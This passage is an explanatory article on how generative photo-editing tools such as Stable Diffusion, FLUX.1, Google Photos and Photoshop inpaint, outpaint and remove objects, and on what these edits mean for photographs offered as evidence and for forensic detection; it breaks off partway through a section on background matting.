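# Generative photo editing: how inpainting, outpainting and object removal work, and what they mean for photographs used as evidence

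## What generative photo editing is and why it matters for evidence

Generative photo editing uses an AI image model to change part of a real photograph. The user picks something to remove, replace or extend, and the model fills the space with new detail generated to fit the surroundings. The whole result usually looks like a photograph, although the camera recorded only some of it.

These tools now come with ordinary phones. Apple (2026) announced in June that its Photos app would get a stronger version of Clean Up, which erases distracting objects, along with Extend, which widens a picture past its edges, and Spatial Reframing, which shifts the apparent position of the camera after the shot. They are part of iOS 27, the iPhone software with a public release date of September 14, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). A few years ago, a convincing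 edit took skill in a program such as Adobe Photoshop and a lot of manual work, as Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) point out in *TGIF2*, a study of how well forensic software copes with such edits. Now a short written request is enough, and they count fake evidence among the risks.

An evidentiary photograph is one offered to prove a fact, whether to a court, an insurer, a company or the public. Doubts about such pictures are nearly as old as photography. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes standards for forensic examiners, dates forensic image analysis to at least 1851. Its draft *Guidelines for Forensic Image Analysis* (2024) describes how Marcus Root put a supposed breakthrough in color photography under a microscope that year and found that someone had colored the pictures by hand.

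### The basic edits, on one photograph

Imagine a photograph of a blue hatchback parked at the curb on a wet street. Its license plate is legible, its rear door is dented, and its reflection is visible in a puddle. Two other cars are behind it, a man is walking past on the sidewalk, and a clock in a shop window shows ten past four.

To remove the man, the user first marks where he is, usually with a mask, a map of the photograph that has a 1 for every pixel the software should replace and a 0 for every pixel it should keep. The model then fills the masked area with new content that fits what surrounds it, a process called inpainting. Most of these tools use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. Many inpainting tools also accept a prompt, a short description of what should appear, so the same mask could yield a lamppost, a dog or a different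 man.

Object removal replaces an object in a photograph with generated background. *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026) defines it as a specialized form of inpainting in which the object has to disappear and the filling has to be realistic and consistent with the scene. The model has to generate this background because the file holds no record of what the object hid from the camera. If a man standing in front of a shop is removed, for example, the model fills the gap with a plausible shop front, perhaps with a door that the real shop lacks.

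Removing the hatchback is harder, because a car affects pixels well outside its own outline. Diffusion models often got shadows and reflections wrong, and could leave the car's reflection in the puddle after removing the car. A stray shadow was one of the few signs of editing that an attentive viewer could hope to spot without software. *ObjectDrop* (2024), a paper from Google Research and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used pairs of real photographs taken before and after someone removed a single object from the scene. A model trained further on those pairs learned to remove the object's effects on the scene as well. Adobe now advertises the same ability for Photoshop's Remove tool, including clearing shadows, reflections and even footprints in one step.

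Outpainting extends a photograph beyond its original frame. If someone widens the street scene to the right, the model may add a hydrant, an empty parking space or a no-parking sign in an area the camera never captured. Photoshop's version is called Generative Expand. Apple suggests using its version, Extend, for edits as minor as straightening a crooked horizon without cropping, which also fills the corners of the picture with generated imagery.

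Background removal separates the car from its surroundings, usually so that the user can put another setting behind it. The edit may leave every pixel of the car unchanged, but it removes the visual evidence that the car was on that street.

In instruction-based editing, the user types or speaks a request, such as "remove the man", and the software works out which pixels to change, so the user doesn't have to draw a mask. Google Photos offers this, and Clubic's *Google Photos* (2026) reported in June that Google was extending it to several European countries, including France. The method is convenient but gives the user less control. *Image Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that written requests can be too imprecise to convey structure or fine detail.

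Any of these edits can be spliced or fully regenerated. In a spliced edit, only the masked pixels change, because the software puts the original ones back everywhere else. In a fully regenerated edit, the model rebuilds every pixel. In an example from Mareen and colleagues, the prompt was "skis", and the fully regenerated version subtly changed the person's teeth, sunglasses and beard, which were all outside the mask. If the street photograph were fully regenerated to remove the man, the license plate could also change slightly.

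### Copying pixels by hand

Older retouching worked with material that a camera had already recorded. Photoshop's Clone Stamp copies pixels from one part of an image to another, as Adobe's *Retouch images with the Clone Stamp tool* explains. To remove a man standing in front of a wall, for example, the user copies a clean patch of wall over him. The Healing Brush works similarly but matches the texture, lighting and shading so that the patch blends in, according to the University of Delaware's *Healing Brush and Patch Tool*. CreativePro, a publication for designers, distinguishes the Clone Stamp and the automated Content-Aware Fill, which reuse what is in the original photo, from the newer Generative Expand, which produces information that was never in it.

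A composite news photograph of two diplomats shows what manual editing involved. Annie Lab's *This 2018 photo of China's top diplomat Yang Jiechi*, a 2021 fact-check, concerns a picture of Yang bowing to Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, at a meeting in Beijing. Some news media had published it in 2020. It spread again in March 2021, when a commentator contrasted the bow with Yang's tough manner at talks in Alaska that week. In the original, from October 8, 2018, both men stand upright and face the camera. Somebody had erased Yang's upright figure and inserted a bowing one, using a head from a Xinhua news agency photograph of a different meeting that June.

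The doctored photograph contains several errors. A picture of a horse hangs on the wall behind the two men. Its hooves are pointed in other photographs of the room, but in the doctored version the hoof behind Yang looks round. Annie Lab suspected that the extra shape was hair and skin from Yang's temple, left over from the standing figure, and the image forensics expert Samuel Meyer agreed. Yang's head had also hidden a star on the Chinese flag, which should have become visible once he bent down but is missing. His shirt cuffs show, which they do not in the original.

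Annie Lab could reconstruct the forgery so fully because every part of it came from an existing image. The remnant of hair came from one published photograph and the head from another. A generative tool could produce the bow without copying a head from another photograph. Inpainting also replaces the whole masked area at once, so a leftover strip of hair is less likely, although a mask drawn too tightly could still leave one.

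A similar case from May 2026 is less clear, because fact-checkers disagree about what kind of tool was used. A post on X showed Donald Trump bowing to Xi Jinping as they shook hands in Beijing. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Shows Trump Bowing To Xi As They Shake Hands*, took the unnaturally blended fingers as a common sign of AI generation. Thai PBS's *Manipulated image of Donald Trump bowing to Xi Jinping in China* reported that an AI detector found no generative AI in a picture of the same supposed bow, but that a second forensic test pointed to digital editing. Both fact-checkers agree that the bow never happened. The best evidence for that comes from outside the picture, in Xinhua's live broadcast, which shows an ordinary handshake.

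### What a photograph can prove

According to SWGDE's draft guidelines, examiners use photographs to establish whether an object was present, read license plates, compare faces and vehicles, work out where a scene is and measure people's height. Grouping these uses into five kinds of fact helps with the cases that follow, because different edits threaten different kinds.

The simplest thing a photograph can show is that something was present. The street photograph could show that the hatchback stood outside the shop, or that the man was there. Object removal can erase either of them, and inpainting with a prompt can add a car that was never there. Replacing the background can make a real car appear on a street where it never stood. Evidence that something was absent is just as vulnerable, since outpainting can add a stretch of curb with no sign forbidding parking.

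Identifying a person or car in a photograph depends on small areas, such as a face, a scar or a license plate. Editing a masked area of a few hundred pixels can make one car appear to be another. Regenerating the whole image can also change a plate, even if the user didn't mean to edit it, because the model redraws everything.

Condition means the state of a thing or a person, such as the dent in the door. Inpainting can add the dent, deepen it or smooth it away. SWGDE's example of an edit that matters is adding bruises to a face. Common sense is little help in spotting this kind of edit, because a car door is equally believable with or without a dent.

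Quantity means the number of objects in the photograph, such as whether there are two or three cars at the curb. Someone editing by hand could add cars with the Clone Stamp, but the copies would match each other, and a careful viewer might notice. A generative tool can make each added car different.

Sequence covers when a photograph was taken and the order of events, such as whether a dent was there before a rental began. An edit could mislead about this by changing a clock, making a wet street look dry or removing a detail that fixes the date. Annie Lab (2023) traced pictures of a Beijing sandstorm to a stock photograph from 2008, when the CCTV Headquarters tower was still under construction and had cranes on its roof. In most of the versions in circulation, somebody had turned the sandy color orange and erased the cranes that dated the picture.

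### Three questions that "authentic" runs together

Lawyers and journalists tend to ask whether a photograph is "authentic", which can mean several things. Forensic Magazine's *A Real Evidence Lead or a Deepfake Fraud?* advises examiners to separate these meanings: a court may want to know whether a file is the same one a party submitted, whether it is an original or a copy, whether it shows signs of tampering, or whether it depicts its subject accurately. Three questions are enough for edited photographs.

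Whether a file was altered is a question about data, and it sometimes has a clear answer. A hash function computes a short code from a file, and if two files give the same code, an examiner can treat them as identical. But SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) warns that such a match cannot show that the scene in the picture is true. Someone could have pushed the hatchback in front of the shop before taking the photograph, which examiners call staging, and the file would still be intact. Files also change for ordinary reasons. Forensic Magazine describes a case in which one attorney received a file by AirDrop, Apple's wireless transfer, and passed it to the other side by text message. Nobody kept the original, and the two sides worked from different copies without realizing it until deliberations had begun.

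Whether an alteration changes what a photograph proves depends on the fact in dispute. Erasing the passing man doesn't affect a claim about the dent in the door, provided the door is unchanged. If he is the suspect or the only witness, the same edit destroys the evidence. SWGDE's guidelines likewise direct examiners toward changes that affect the meaning or content of an image.

Pixels are poor evidence of whether anyone meant to deceive. Whoever took the cranes off the Beijing tower may have wanted a cleaner picture, and whoever later shared it as new may not have known there were cranes. When software regenerates the whole image, a person can change a license plate without meaning to or noticing. Establishing intent takes evidence of what people asked the software to do, what they said about the picture, and what they stood to gain.

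### Ways of finding out

Forensic analysis looks for traces in the picture itself, such as uneven compression, breaks in the sensor's noise pattern or odd transitions at the border of an edit. Forgery localization software marks where an image was changed, while synthetic image detection scores the whole image as real or AI-made. Both can miss edits. SWGDE says even a trained examiner may fail to detect manipulation in a single image, so it recommends comparing several of the same subject. Detection tools can also flag genuine photographs. Some rated an AFP news photograph of a giant display welcoming Xi, with Egyptian and Chinese flags, as likely fabricated, but Annie Lab (2026) confirmed it was genuine.

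An invisible watermark is a signal that an AI tool hides in a picture's pixels and that a matching detector can read. Apple says its Photos app will automatically add Google's SynthID watermark to pictures that users adjust with the app's AI features. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a photo is unedited, because many AI tools don't add one and the Clone Stamp never did.

Signed edit history is a record of a photograph's origin and changes that travels with the file under a cryptographic signature, which makes later tampering with the record detectable. The main standard is Content Credentials, also called C2PA after the coalition behind it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, an early 2026 Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, assesses this method alongside watermarks and fingerprinting, which recognizes a picture by comparing a compact summary of its content with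 stored summaries. Of these methods, only a signed edit history can list the steps between the camera and the finished picture, provided the software recorded them and the record is still attached.

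## How Stable Diffusion fills a masked area

Companies that build generative editing into phones and photo programs mostly keep their models private, but Stable Diffusion's developers published its design and in 2022 released the trained network, so anyone can run it and examine each stage. One version is made specifically for inpainting. Following a single edit through the software shows where the new content comes from and why the rest of the photograph can also change.

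### Learning to remove noise

The training method goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who taught a neural network to clean up pictures that they had damaged on purpose. In each round of training, the program picks an image, picks a step number between 1 and 1,000, draws a field of random noise and mixes the two:

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

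The value of a depends on the step number and falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000, where nothing recognizable is left. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and estimates the noise. The program compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the squared difference. It then repeats the process with another image.

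A network can only remove noise well if it has learned what pictures usually look like. Suppose noise has reduced a tire against a curb to a dark smudge above a pale stripe. To separate the smudge from the noise, the network must have learned a good deal about tires and curbs from other pictures. The detail it later invents also comes from what it learned from those pictures.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at step 1,000. The network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of it and adds back a little fresh noise, then repeats this at step 999 and so on down. Because the starting noise and the added noise are random, running the same request twice gives two different pictures. Later methods need far fewer steps. Stable Diffusion's developers used 50 when they evaluated it, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card*,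 a technical description that two of them wrote.

### Working on a compressed picture

Ho and colleagues noticed that most of the information their models needed to store an image exactly went into detail that people cannot perceive. Processing that detail took a lot of computing. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues estimated in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that training the strongest pixel-based models could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor. They instead compressed the picture first and ran the diffusion on the compressed version.

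An autoencoder, or VAE, does the compressing. It has two halves: an encoder that turns the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into a picture. Adding and removing noise happens only in the latent, which is why Stable Diffusion counts as a latent diffusion model. Its autoencoder divides the width and the height by eight and stores four numbers in each cell of the resulting grid, where the photograph has three color values for each pixel. Here is what that does to the street photograph with the blue hatchback, if it measures 1024 by 1024 pixels:

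| | In the photograph | In the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1024 × 1024 pixels, 3,145,728 numbers | 128 × 128 cells, 65,536 numbers |
| Square mask over the man | 256 × 256 pixels, 6.25% of the picture | 32 × 32 cells, 6.25% of the latent |
| One digit on the license plate, 16 pixels high and 8 wide | 128 pixels, 384 numbers | 2 cells, 8 numbers |

The encoder reduces every 48 numbers to one throughout the picture. It also draws on pixels around each cell, and the decoder draws on nearby cells, but two cells are still very little space for a digit. A 3 and an 8 differ by a couple of strokes, each a pixel or two wide at this size. If the latent doesn't preserve that difference, the decoder has to produce a digit-like shape without it, which is why small text garbles. Larger text can become small enough to garble if an editing program shrinks the photo first. When a phone photo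 goes from 4,032 pixels across to 1,024, a digit that was 63 pixels high ends up at 16.

The way Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoder makes such errors harder to spot. A decoder trained only for pixel-by-pixel accuracy tends to produce blur where it lacks information. They added a measure of visual similarity and a second network that scores how real small patches look, which push the decoder toward sharp, natural texture, so a wrong digit may come out crisp. They also warned that the autoencoder could become a bottleneck for tasks that need fine pixel accuracy. They were referring to versions that shrink each side of the image by a factor of four, and Stable Diffusion shrinks each side even more, by a factor of eight.

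Hugging Face's model card lists two limitations that are easy to confuse. The autoencoder is lossy and can damage writing in the original photograph. The model also cannot render legible text, which affects any new sign or license plate it generates inside the mask.

### Following a prompt

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent its words in context. The denoising network takes these in through cross-attention. At several points, it compares each location in the latent with each vector, and the vectors that match best influence that location most. With the prompt "a red fire hydrant beside a shop", some locations come to depend mostly on "hydrant" and others on "shop".

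The developers left out the caption in a tenth of the training examples, so the network can also estimate noise without any text. At each step the program asks for both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

noise estimate = estimate without prompt + g · (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The evaluation on the model card covers values of the guidance scale, g, from 1.5 to 8. A higher value makes the result follow the prompt more closely. At any value, the prompt works as a description of a picture, because the network was trained on captions, not instructions. This causes problems when someone wants to remove an object.

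### Putting the known area back at every step

So far the model makes a whole picture from noise. To fill a hole in an existing photograph, it also has to take account of everything around the hole. Researchers published an influential solution in 2022 that needs no new training at all. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, took an ordinary diffusion model that worked directly on pixels and changed only what happens between steps. After each denoising step, the program throws away the model's version of the area outside the mask and puts the original photograph there, with just enough noise added to match the current step. With M standing for the mask, the rule is:

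x(t−1) = (1 − M) · known + M · generated

In the street photograph, M is 1 over the man. Each step restores the curb and the shop window, a little clearer each time, while the noise over the man gradually turns into something that fits them. The fill fits because the network processes the whole picture at once, so its estimate inside the mask depends on what lies outside.

This simple version often failed. In one example, the model filled a hole in a photograph of a dog with fur that matched the dog's coat but made no sense as part of the animal. Lugmayr and colleagues traced the fault to the known pixels, which the program inserts without regard to what the model has generated so far. The model then adjusts the picture to make the two areas fit together, but the next insertion disrupts the fit. They addressed this by adding noise to the combined picture, denoising it again, and repeating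 the cycle, which gives the model more chances to make the areas fit. The benefit leveled off after about ten repetitions. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) applies the same method outside photography, to fill in dead regions of a particle detector.

*Blended Latent Diffusion* (Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski, 2022) applied the idea to the latent and combined it with a prompt. An earlier version of the method, which worked on pixels, took about 25 minutes per edit, and the new one was roughly ten times faster. The program encodes the photograph once and shrinks the mask to the size of the latent. At each step it denoises the latent guided by the prompt, adds a matching amount of noise to the original latent, and joins the two along the mask by the same rule as RePaint. The decoder turns the result into pixels only after the last step.

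Shrinking the mask causes errors at its edges. A mask over an overhead cable may be narrower than one eight-pixel cell, and Avrahami and colleagues found that edits with such thin masks could have little effect or none. They worked around this by starting with a wider mask and narrowing it during denoising. Edge cells also mix information from both sides of the boundary. *When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough* (2026) gives a video example in which the blue outline of a T-shirt leaked into the reconstruction even though the mask covered the shirt. Widening the mask removed the outline. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) measured errors across 10,000 images and masks, and the correction network it introduces was most active at the mask edges and in areas where the mask was soft.

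### A network that takes the mask as input

The other approach is to train the network for the job, which is what the developers of Stable Diffusion did for the inpainting version. The ordinary network takes four channels as input, one for each of the four numbers in a latent cell. The inpainting network takes nine:

- four for the noisy latent that it is cleaning up
- four for the latent of the photograph with the masked area blanked out
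- one for the mask itself

For the street photograph, that makes nine grids of 128 by 128 numbers at every step. The network now receives the surroundings without added noise from the first step. In RePaint, by contrast, the known area is almost pure noise during the early steps, when the model sets the rough layout of the picture.

According to Hugging Face's model card, the developers began with an existing version of Stable Diffusion and set the weights of the five new channels to zero, so the extra inputs had no effect at first. After 595,000 steps of regular training, they ran another 440,000 on inpainting with computer-generated masks, a quarter of which covered the whole picture. Stability AI's *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 inpainting* describes a successor with the same compression factor of eight and the masked photograph as an additional input.

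The new version scored 1.00 on FID, compared with 1.50 for the inpainting model from Rombach and colleagues. FID measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones, and lower is better. On LPIPS, which compares each filled picture with the original, the new version did no better than the older model (0.141 against 0.137, where lower is again better). The fillings therefore became more realistic as a group without coming any closer to what had been behind the mask, which hardly matters for a holiday picture but does matter for a photograph offered as evidence.

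### Outpainting uses a mask outside the frame

Outpainting uses the same process as inpainting. To widen the street photograph by 256 pixels on the right, the program creates a canvas of 1280 by 1024 pixels, places the photograph on the left, and sets the mask to 0 over the photograph and 1 over the empty strip, which makes up 20% of the new picture. It then inpaints the strip.

The difference is that the surroundings give the model less information about the new strip than about a hole in the middle of a picture. A hole has known pixels on every side, and lines such as the curb are visible both to its left and to its right. The strip touches the photograph along only one edge, and its far side is 256 pixels from the nearest recorded pixel.

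Lugmayr and colleagues tested an extreme version of this, in which their model, RePaint, received only the central 64 by 64 pixels of a 256 by 256 image and had to generate the other 94%. When people compared its results with those of LaMa, a strong older method of a different type, they chose RePaint's as more realistic about 75% of the time for faces and 80% for general images. Yet by LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, LaMa's pictures were closer to the originals on both sets. The researchers argue that LPIPS is unsuitable here because RePaint can produce a different but equally sensible scene. That is fair if the goal is a good picture, but it also means that viewers can learn almost nothing about what was beyond the frame from how convincing an extended photograph looks.

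### Why a removed object can come back as another

If a user masks a man on a sidewalk to remove him, Stable Diffusion may fill the area with a mailbox or a woman with a shopping bag instead of empty sidewalk. This results from how the model learned to fill masked areas.

During inpainting training, a program hid part of a complete picture and the network learned to recover what was there. The program placed masks over people and cars as well as walls and sky, and when a mask covered a pedestrian, the best answer was a pedestrian. Nothing taught the network to prefer background, so a person is a reasonable way to fill a person-sized gap on a busy sidewalk. Lugmayr and colleagues make the same point about RePaint, which may fill a hole with anything that would fit in among its training pictures.

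Evidence left outside the mask makes this more likely. If the man's shadow still lies across the pavement, a picture with something in the gap to cast it is more consistent than one without. A shoe that sticks out of a carelessly drawn mask has the same effect, as do traces that leak through at the edges of a latent mask.

The prompt "Remove the man" may well lead the model to draw a man, because the model treats prompts as captions. Describing the desired scene works better, for example "empty sidewalk in front of a shop". The developers did something similar in their own evaluation. Because the model required text, they used the prompt "photograph of a beautiful empty scene, highest quality settings" for every picture. Users can also widen the mask to include the man's shadow, or generate several backgrounds and keep the one that looks best.

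### What happens to the pixels outside the mask

Both ways of inpainting in the latent end with the decoder, which rebuilds the entire picture. Even if the program kept every latent cell outside the mask unchanged, the license plate and the dent would still go through the autoencoder and come out slightly different. Avrahami and colleagues found that when they encoded a photograph and decoded it without editing it, the result often visibly differed from the original, most noticeably in faces and other fine detail.

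If the software stops there, the result is a fully regenerated edit. For a spliced edit, it carries out one more operation, this time on pixels:

final picture = (1 − M) · original + M · generated

This step resembles the rule from RePaint, but it comes after the decoder, so pixels outside the mask return to exactly their original values. In the example, that is 983,040 of the 1,048,576 pixels. RePaint also preserves these pixels exactly, but needs no extra operation because it works directly on pixels, without an autoencoder.

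The clearest account of what the autoencoder does to the unedited area comes from Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. They were interested in sensor noise, the fine grain that a camera adds to a picture. Part of it is a fixed pattern caused by tiny differences between the pixels of the sensor, and forensic examiners use that pattern to link a photograph to a particular camera. Nebioglu and colleagues give a short proof that an autoencoder should weaken this grain:

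1. Treat a photograph x as a scene s plus sensor noise n.
2. Assume that the latent z stores the scene but almost nothing about the noise. Noise is random and takes a lot of space to store, and the latent has little to spare.
3. A decoder trained to minimize squared error does best by producing the average of all the photographs that would share the latent z. Those photographs show the same scene with different noise, so the noise largely cancels out.
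4. By a standard law of probability, the variance of the photographs equals the variance of the reconstructions plus the average variance that remains among photographs with the same latent. The noise belongs to that remainder, so the reconstructions lack it. They have less power than the originals at the high frequencies where noise dominates.

The second step is the weak point because, as Nebioglu and colleagues acknowledge, experience supports it but nothing guarantees it. Real autoencoders don't fit the third step exactly either, because Rombach and colleagues trained theirs on more than squared error to avoid the blur that such averaging produces. The argument is best taken as an explanation of an effect that one can measure directly.

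Nebioglu and colleagues compared the frequency content of the unedited background before and after different stages of the process. Encoding and decoding alone shifted it by 17.9 units. Adding the denoising network, with the latent held fixed, raised the shift to 18.2, and the complete inpainting process raised it to 18.4. The autoencoder therefore caused about 97% of the shift. In a separate calculation, 43% of all the change in a typical inpainted picture lay outside the masked area. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026), in *DiffusionPrint*, found the same loss of high frequencies in real image patches that had passed through Stable Diffusion 2.1, its larger successor SDXL and FLUX.

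Some of this damage matters only to specialists. The sensor pattern that could tie the street photograph to one phone disappears from a fully regenerated version, and reappears outside the mask if the software pastes the original pixels back. Other changes affect the content. In one example from Nebioglu and colleagues, the mask covered a person's nose, but the area around the eye came out distorted. They also used a face-recognition network to compare regenerated faces outside the mask with the originals. The average similarity score was 0.912, where an unchanged face scores 1. Nobody would take the person for someone else, but small details may have changed, which matters if a dispute is about a small scar or a faint bruise.

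### Why software doesn't always restore the original

Nebioglu and colleagues see no fundamental reason to keep the regenerated background once the filling is complete. But restoring the original background can be difficult in practice. The autoencoder can shift colors slightly, so a patch of generated pavement may not quite match the original pavement next to it. Avrahami and colleagues got noticeable seams when they pasted the original back directly. They also tried Poisson blending, which matches the changes in brightness across the border, but it altered the colors of the edited area. They preferred to adjust the decoder separately for each photograph until it reproduced the background well. In *Lazy Diffusion Transformer for Interactive Image Editing* (2024), however, Poisson blending gave results comparable to those of a larger special-purpose decoder, and took 35 milliseconds on average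 compared with the decoder's 800.

If the mask covers only the hatchback, pasting the original pixels back everywhere else also restores the car's reflection in the puddle. To remove the reflection, the user has to mask it too, so the model generates more of the picture.

A single setting can determine whether an edit made with Stable Diffusion is spliced. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running such models, returns the fully regenerated picture by default but has an option to restore the surroundings. Automatic1111, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, has a setting named "Only masked" with a similar effect, and Photoshop's Generative Fill restores the background automatically. The person making the edit may not know which kind of picture they have produced, and the two kinds can look the same on a phone screen.

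Splicing is the safer choice for an honest user because it leaves the dented door as the camera recorded it. It also helps a dishonest user, because many detectors miss a forged dent when the rest of the photograph still has its genuine sensor noise.

### What FLUX.1 changed

FLUX.1 belongs to the next generation of open models. Black Forest Labs, a company founded by several of Stable Diffusion's original developers, released it in 2024. Mareen and colleagues explain that it replaces two central parts of Stable Diffusion's design.

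One difference between Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 is the network. Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net, which processes the latent at several resolutions and relies heavily on filters that each cover a small area. FLUX.1 uses a large transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It divides the latent into patches and processes each one using information taken directly from every other patch and from the words of the prompt. This helps to keep distant parts of a picture consistent, for example when the shop fronts on either side of a gap have to line up.

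The other is the training method, flow matching. In its simplest form, it mixes image and noise along a straight line:

noisy image = (1 − t) · image + t · noise, with t between 0 and 1

The network learns the direction that leads from the noise back to the image, and it generates an image by taking steps in that direction. Straight paths are easier to follow in a few steps. In the finished photograph, the difference is mostly in quality, because the model still starts with noise and ends with invented content that looks plausible.

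FLUX.1 also kept the autoencoder but stores 16 numbers in each cell, where Stable Diffusion stores four. The 1024 by 1024 photograph shrinks by a factor of 12 instead of 48, and the digit on the license plate gets 32 numbers instead of eight. This reduces the damage. Nebioglu and colleagues measured how much disturbance remained in the unedited background and got 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.18 for SDXL and 1.63 for the inpainting version of FLUX.1. RePaint, which has no autoencoder, scored zero, but it took about nine minutes to fill one small image on an older graphics processor.

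*When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough*, from February 2026, likewise finds that the autoencoder still limits inpainting in latent space, though less so as models improve. A newer model may therefore preserve a license plate that Stable Diffusion would have garbled, and a viewer is less likely to notice that the whole picture passed through the model.

Open models from 2025, such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, offer instruction-based editing, in which the user doesn't draw a mask. Splicing depends on a mask, so the software has to work out which changes the user wanted before it can restore the rest of the original photograph.

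## How Google Photos and Photoshop turn the model into an editing button

To remove the man from the street photograph in Google Photos, the user opens the editor, circles him with a finger and taps Erase. Google's *Edit your photos*, the app's help page, explains these actions but not the processing behind them. The software has to find the man's outline, determine how much of his surroundings to change, generate a background and fit it into a photograph much larger than most models can handle. Researchers at Google and Adobe have published methods for most of these steps. Their papers show how such a tool can work, but the apps themselves may work differently.

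### From a circle to an outline

Segmentation means working out which pixels of a photograph belong to which object. Segment Anything, a public model that Meta released in 2023, does this in two stages. A large network processes the photograph once and stores a description of each small area. A much smaller network then combines that description with the position of the user's tap and returns an outline. Only the small network has to run again when the user taps somewhere else, so corrections are nearly instant. *ObjectDrop* used Segment Anything to outline the objects in its training photographs.

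When a user taps a man's jacket, they may want to select the jacket, the man, or the man and the bag he is carrying. Because a single tap is ambiguous, Segment Anything proposes several outlines and scores each one. Circling an object gives the software more information, and Google Photos also lets the user add objects to the selection or subtract them. Apple's Clean Up tries to recognize unwanted objects automatically, but Engadget's *How to use the AI Clean Up tool in iOS 27* warns that this doesn't always work and recommends circling them.

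If the outline of the man's leg mistakenly includes part of the hatchback's bumper, the model replaces that part too, along with any scratch on it.

### Removing the shadow as well

The outline covers the man but not his shadow, and a leftover shadow can lead the model to generate another person in the gap. Widening the mask to cover the shadow discards pavement that the camera did record, only darker, and the model then has to generate it. A program can safely widen a mask by a few pixels to catch stray hairs and blurred edges, but a long evening shadow has to be handled another way.

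*ObjectDrop* masks only the object but trains the model to change pixels outside the mask too, using photographs taken before and after the object was removed. Photographers took 2,500 of these pairs with the camera on a tripod, so that little besides the object changed. Most inpainting models receive an image with the object blanked out, but this one receives the object as well, which helps when the object is partly transparent or the mask is imprecise.

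The second photograph of each pair showed the real scene without the object, so the researchers could compare their results with it, which is a stricter test than asking whether a filling looks plausible. On 100 new pairs, the extra training reduced the squared error by roughly a third. The researchers also asked 50 people to compare pairs of results from other photographs. Participants preferred *ObjectDrop* to two general editors that follow written instructions, Emu Edit (64% of the time) and MGIE (86.5%). The model could also remove buildings, although the training set had no examples of this.

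With this method, the mask no longer shows where the edit ends, so an app can't just restore the original pixels outside the mask. It could instead compare the generated picture with the original and keep the generated version wherever the two differ strongly. An oil stain in the man's shadow might then change, although the user never marked it.

Adding an object was harder than removing one, and 2,500 pairs were too few. The researchers therefore used their removal model to make more. They chose 700,000 images from a collection of 14 million, removed an object and its effects from each, and discarded about half because the object had hardly affected its surroundings. They then pasted each object back without its shadow or reflection. This gave them 350,000 examples for which the original photograph was the correct answer. In tests on new scenes, people preferred the resulting model to two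 earlier ones, choosing it over AnyDoor about 89% of the time and over Paint-by-Example about 97% of the time. The researchers warn that its shadows can look realistic and still point the wrong way. An examiner could check their direction against other shadows in the scene, but few casual viewers would.

### Generating, enlarging and blending

Google described an early version of prompted inpainting, Imagen Editor, in 2023. Wang and Montgomery (2023) explain in *Imagen Editor and EditBench* that earlier models were trained with masks made of random boxes and brush strokes, which often covered a patch of background or cut across the edge of an object. A model could fill many of those gaps from the surroundings alone, so it learned to rely little on the prompt. For Imagen Editor, an object detector placed the masks over whole objects, which left fewer clues in the surroundings and forced the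 model to use the text. In human ratings of how well the results matched their prompts, Imagen Editor scored 10 to 13% higher than the next best model.

This training helps when the user wants to add or replace something. It may not help when the user only wants to remove something, because every such mask in training covered an object. Google did not release Imagen Editor to the public, citing concerns about responsible AI. Its Photos app now has a similar feature called Reimagine, which lets the user select part of a picture and describe what should be there.

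Imagen Editor first generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side, adding detail each time. Each pixel of the first picture covers 256 pixels of the last, so a digit on the hatchback's license plate that is 16 pixels high and 8 wide in the last picture would take up half a pixel in the first. All three models also receive the original photograph and the mask at full size, which helps them match the surroundings, but the enlarging models make up the fine detail inside the mask.

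Most phone photographs are wider than the 1,024 pixels the model accepts, so an app can cut out a square around the man, perhaps 2,048 pixels wide, and shrink it to fit. After generation, the app enlarges the result and puts it back. Each generated pixel then covers four in the photograph, which can leave the patch smoother than the grainy pavement around it unless the app sharpens it or adds grain. To hide the join, software often fades the mask from 1 to 0 over several pixels, so that the generated and original colors mix along the edge.

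Google recommends Magic Eraser for quick fixes on small areas and distinguishes it from the generative Erase tool in Magic Editor. Google does not specify in its help page or launch posts what image size the tools work at, how far they widen a mask, or whether the app restores the original pixels around an edit. Restoring them would make the result a splice rather than a fully regenerated image.

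### Background removal, one hair at a time

Background removal also starts with segmentation, but the edge of the subject stays in the finished picture. Segmentation assigns each pixel to either the subject or the background, which gives a hard outline. That works fairly well along the roof of a car. But a strand of hair is often narrower than a pixel, so the camera records a mixture of the hair's color and the color of whatever is behind it.

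Matting estimates the proportions of that mixture. For each pixel, it solves this equation:

I = αF + (1 − α)B

I is the recorded color, F is the color of the subject and B is the color of the background. Alpha, or α, is the share of the pixel that the subject covers, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

Suppose someone wants to move the man in the street photograph to a park. He has dark brown curls, and the wall behind him is pale. One strand at the edge of his hair covers 40% of a pixel. In the table, color values represent amounts of light on a scale from 0 to 255.

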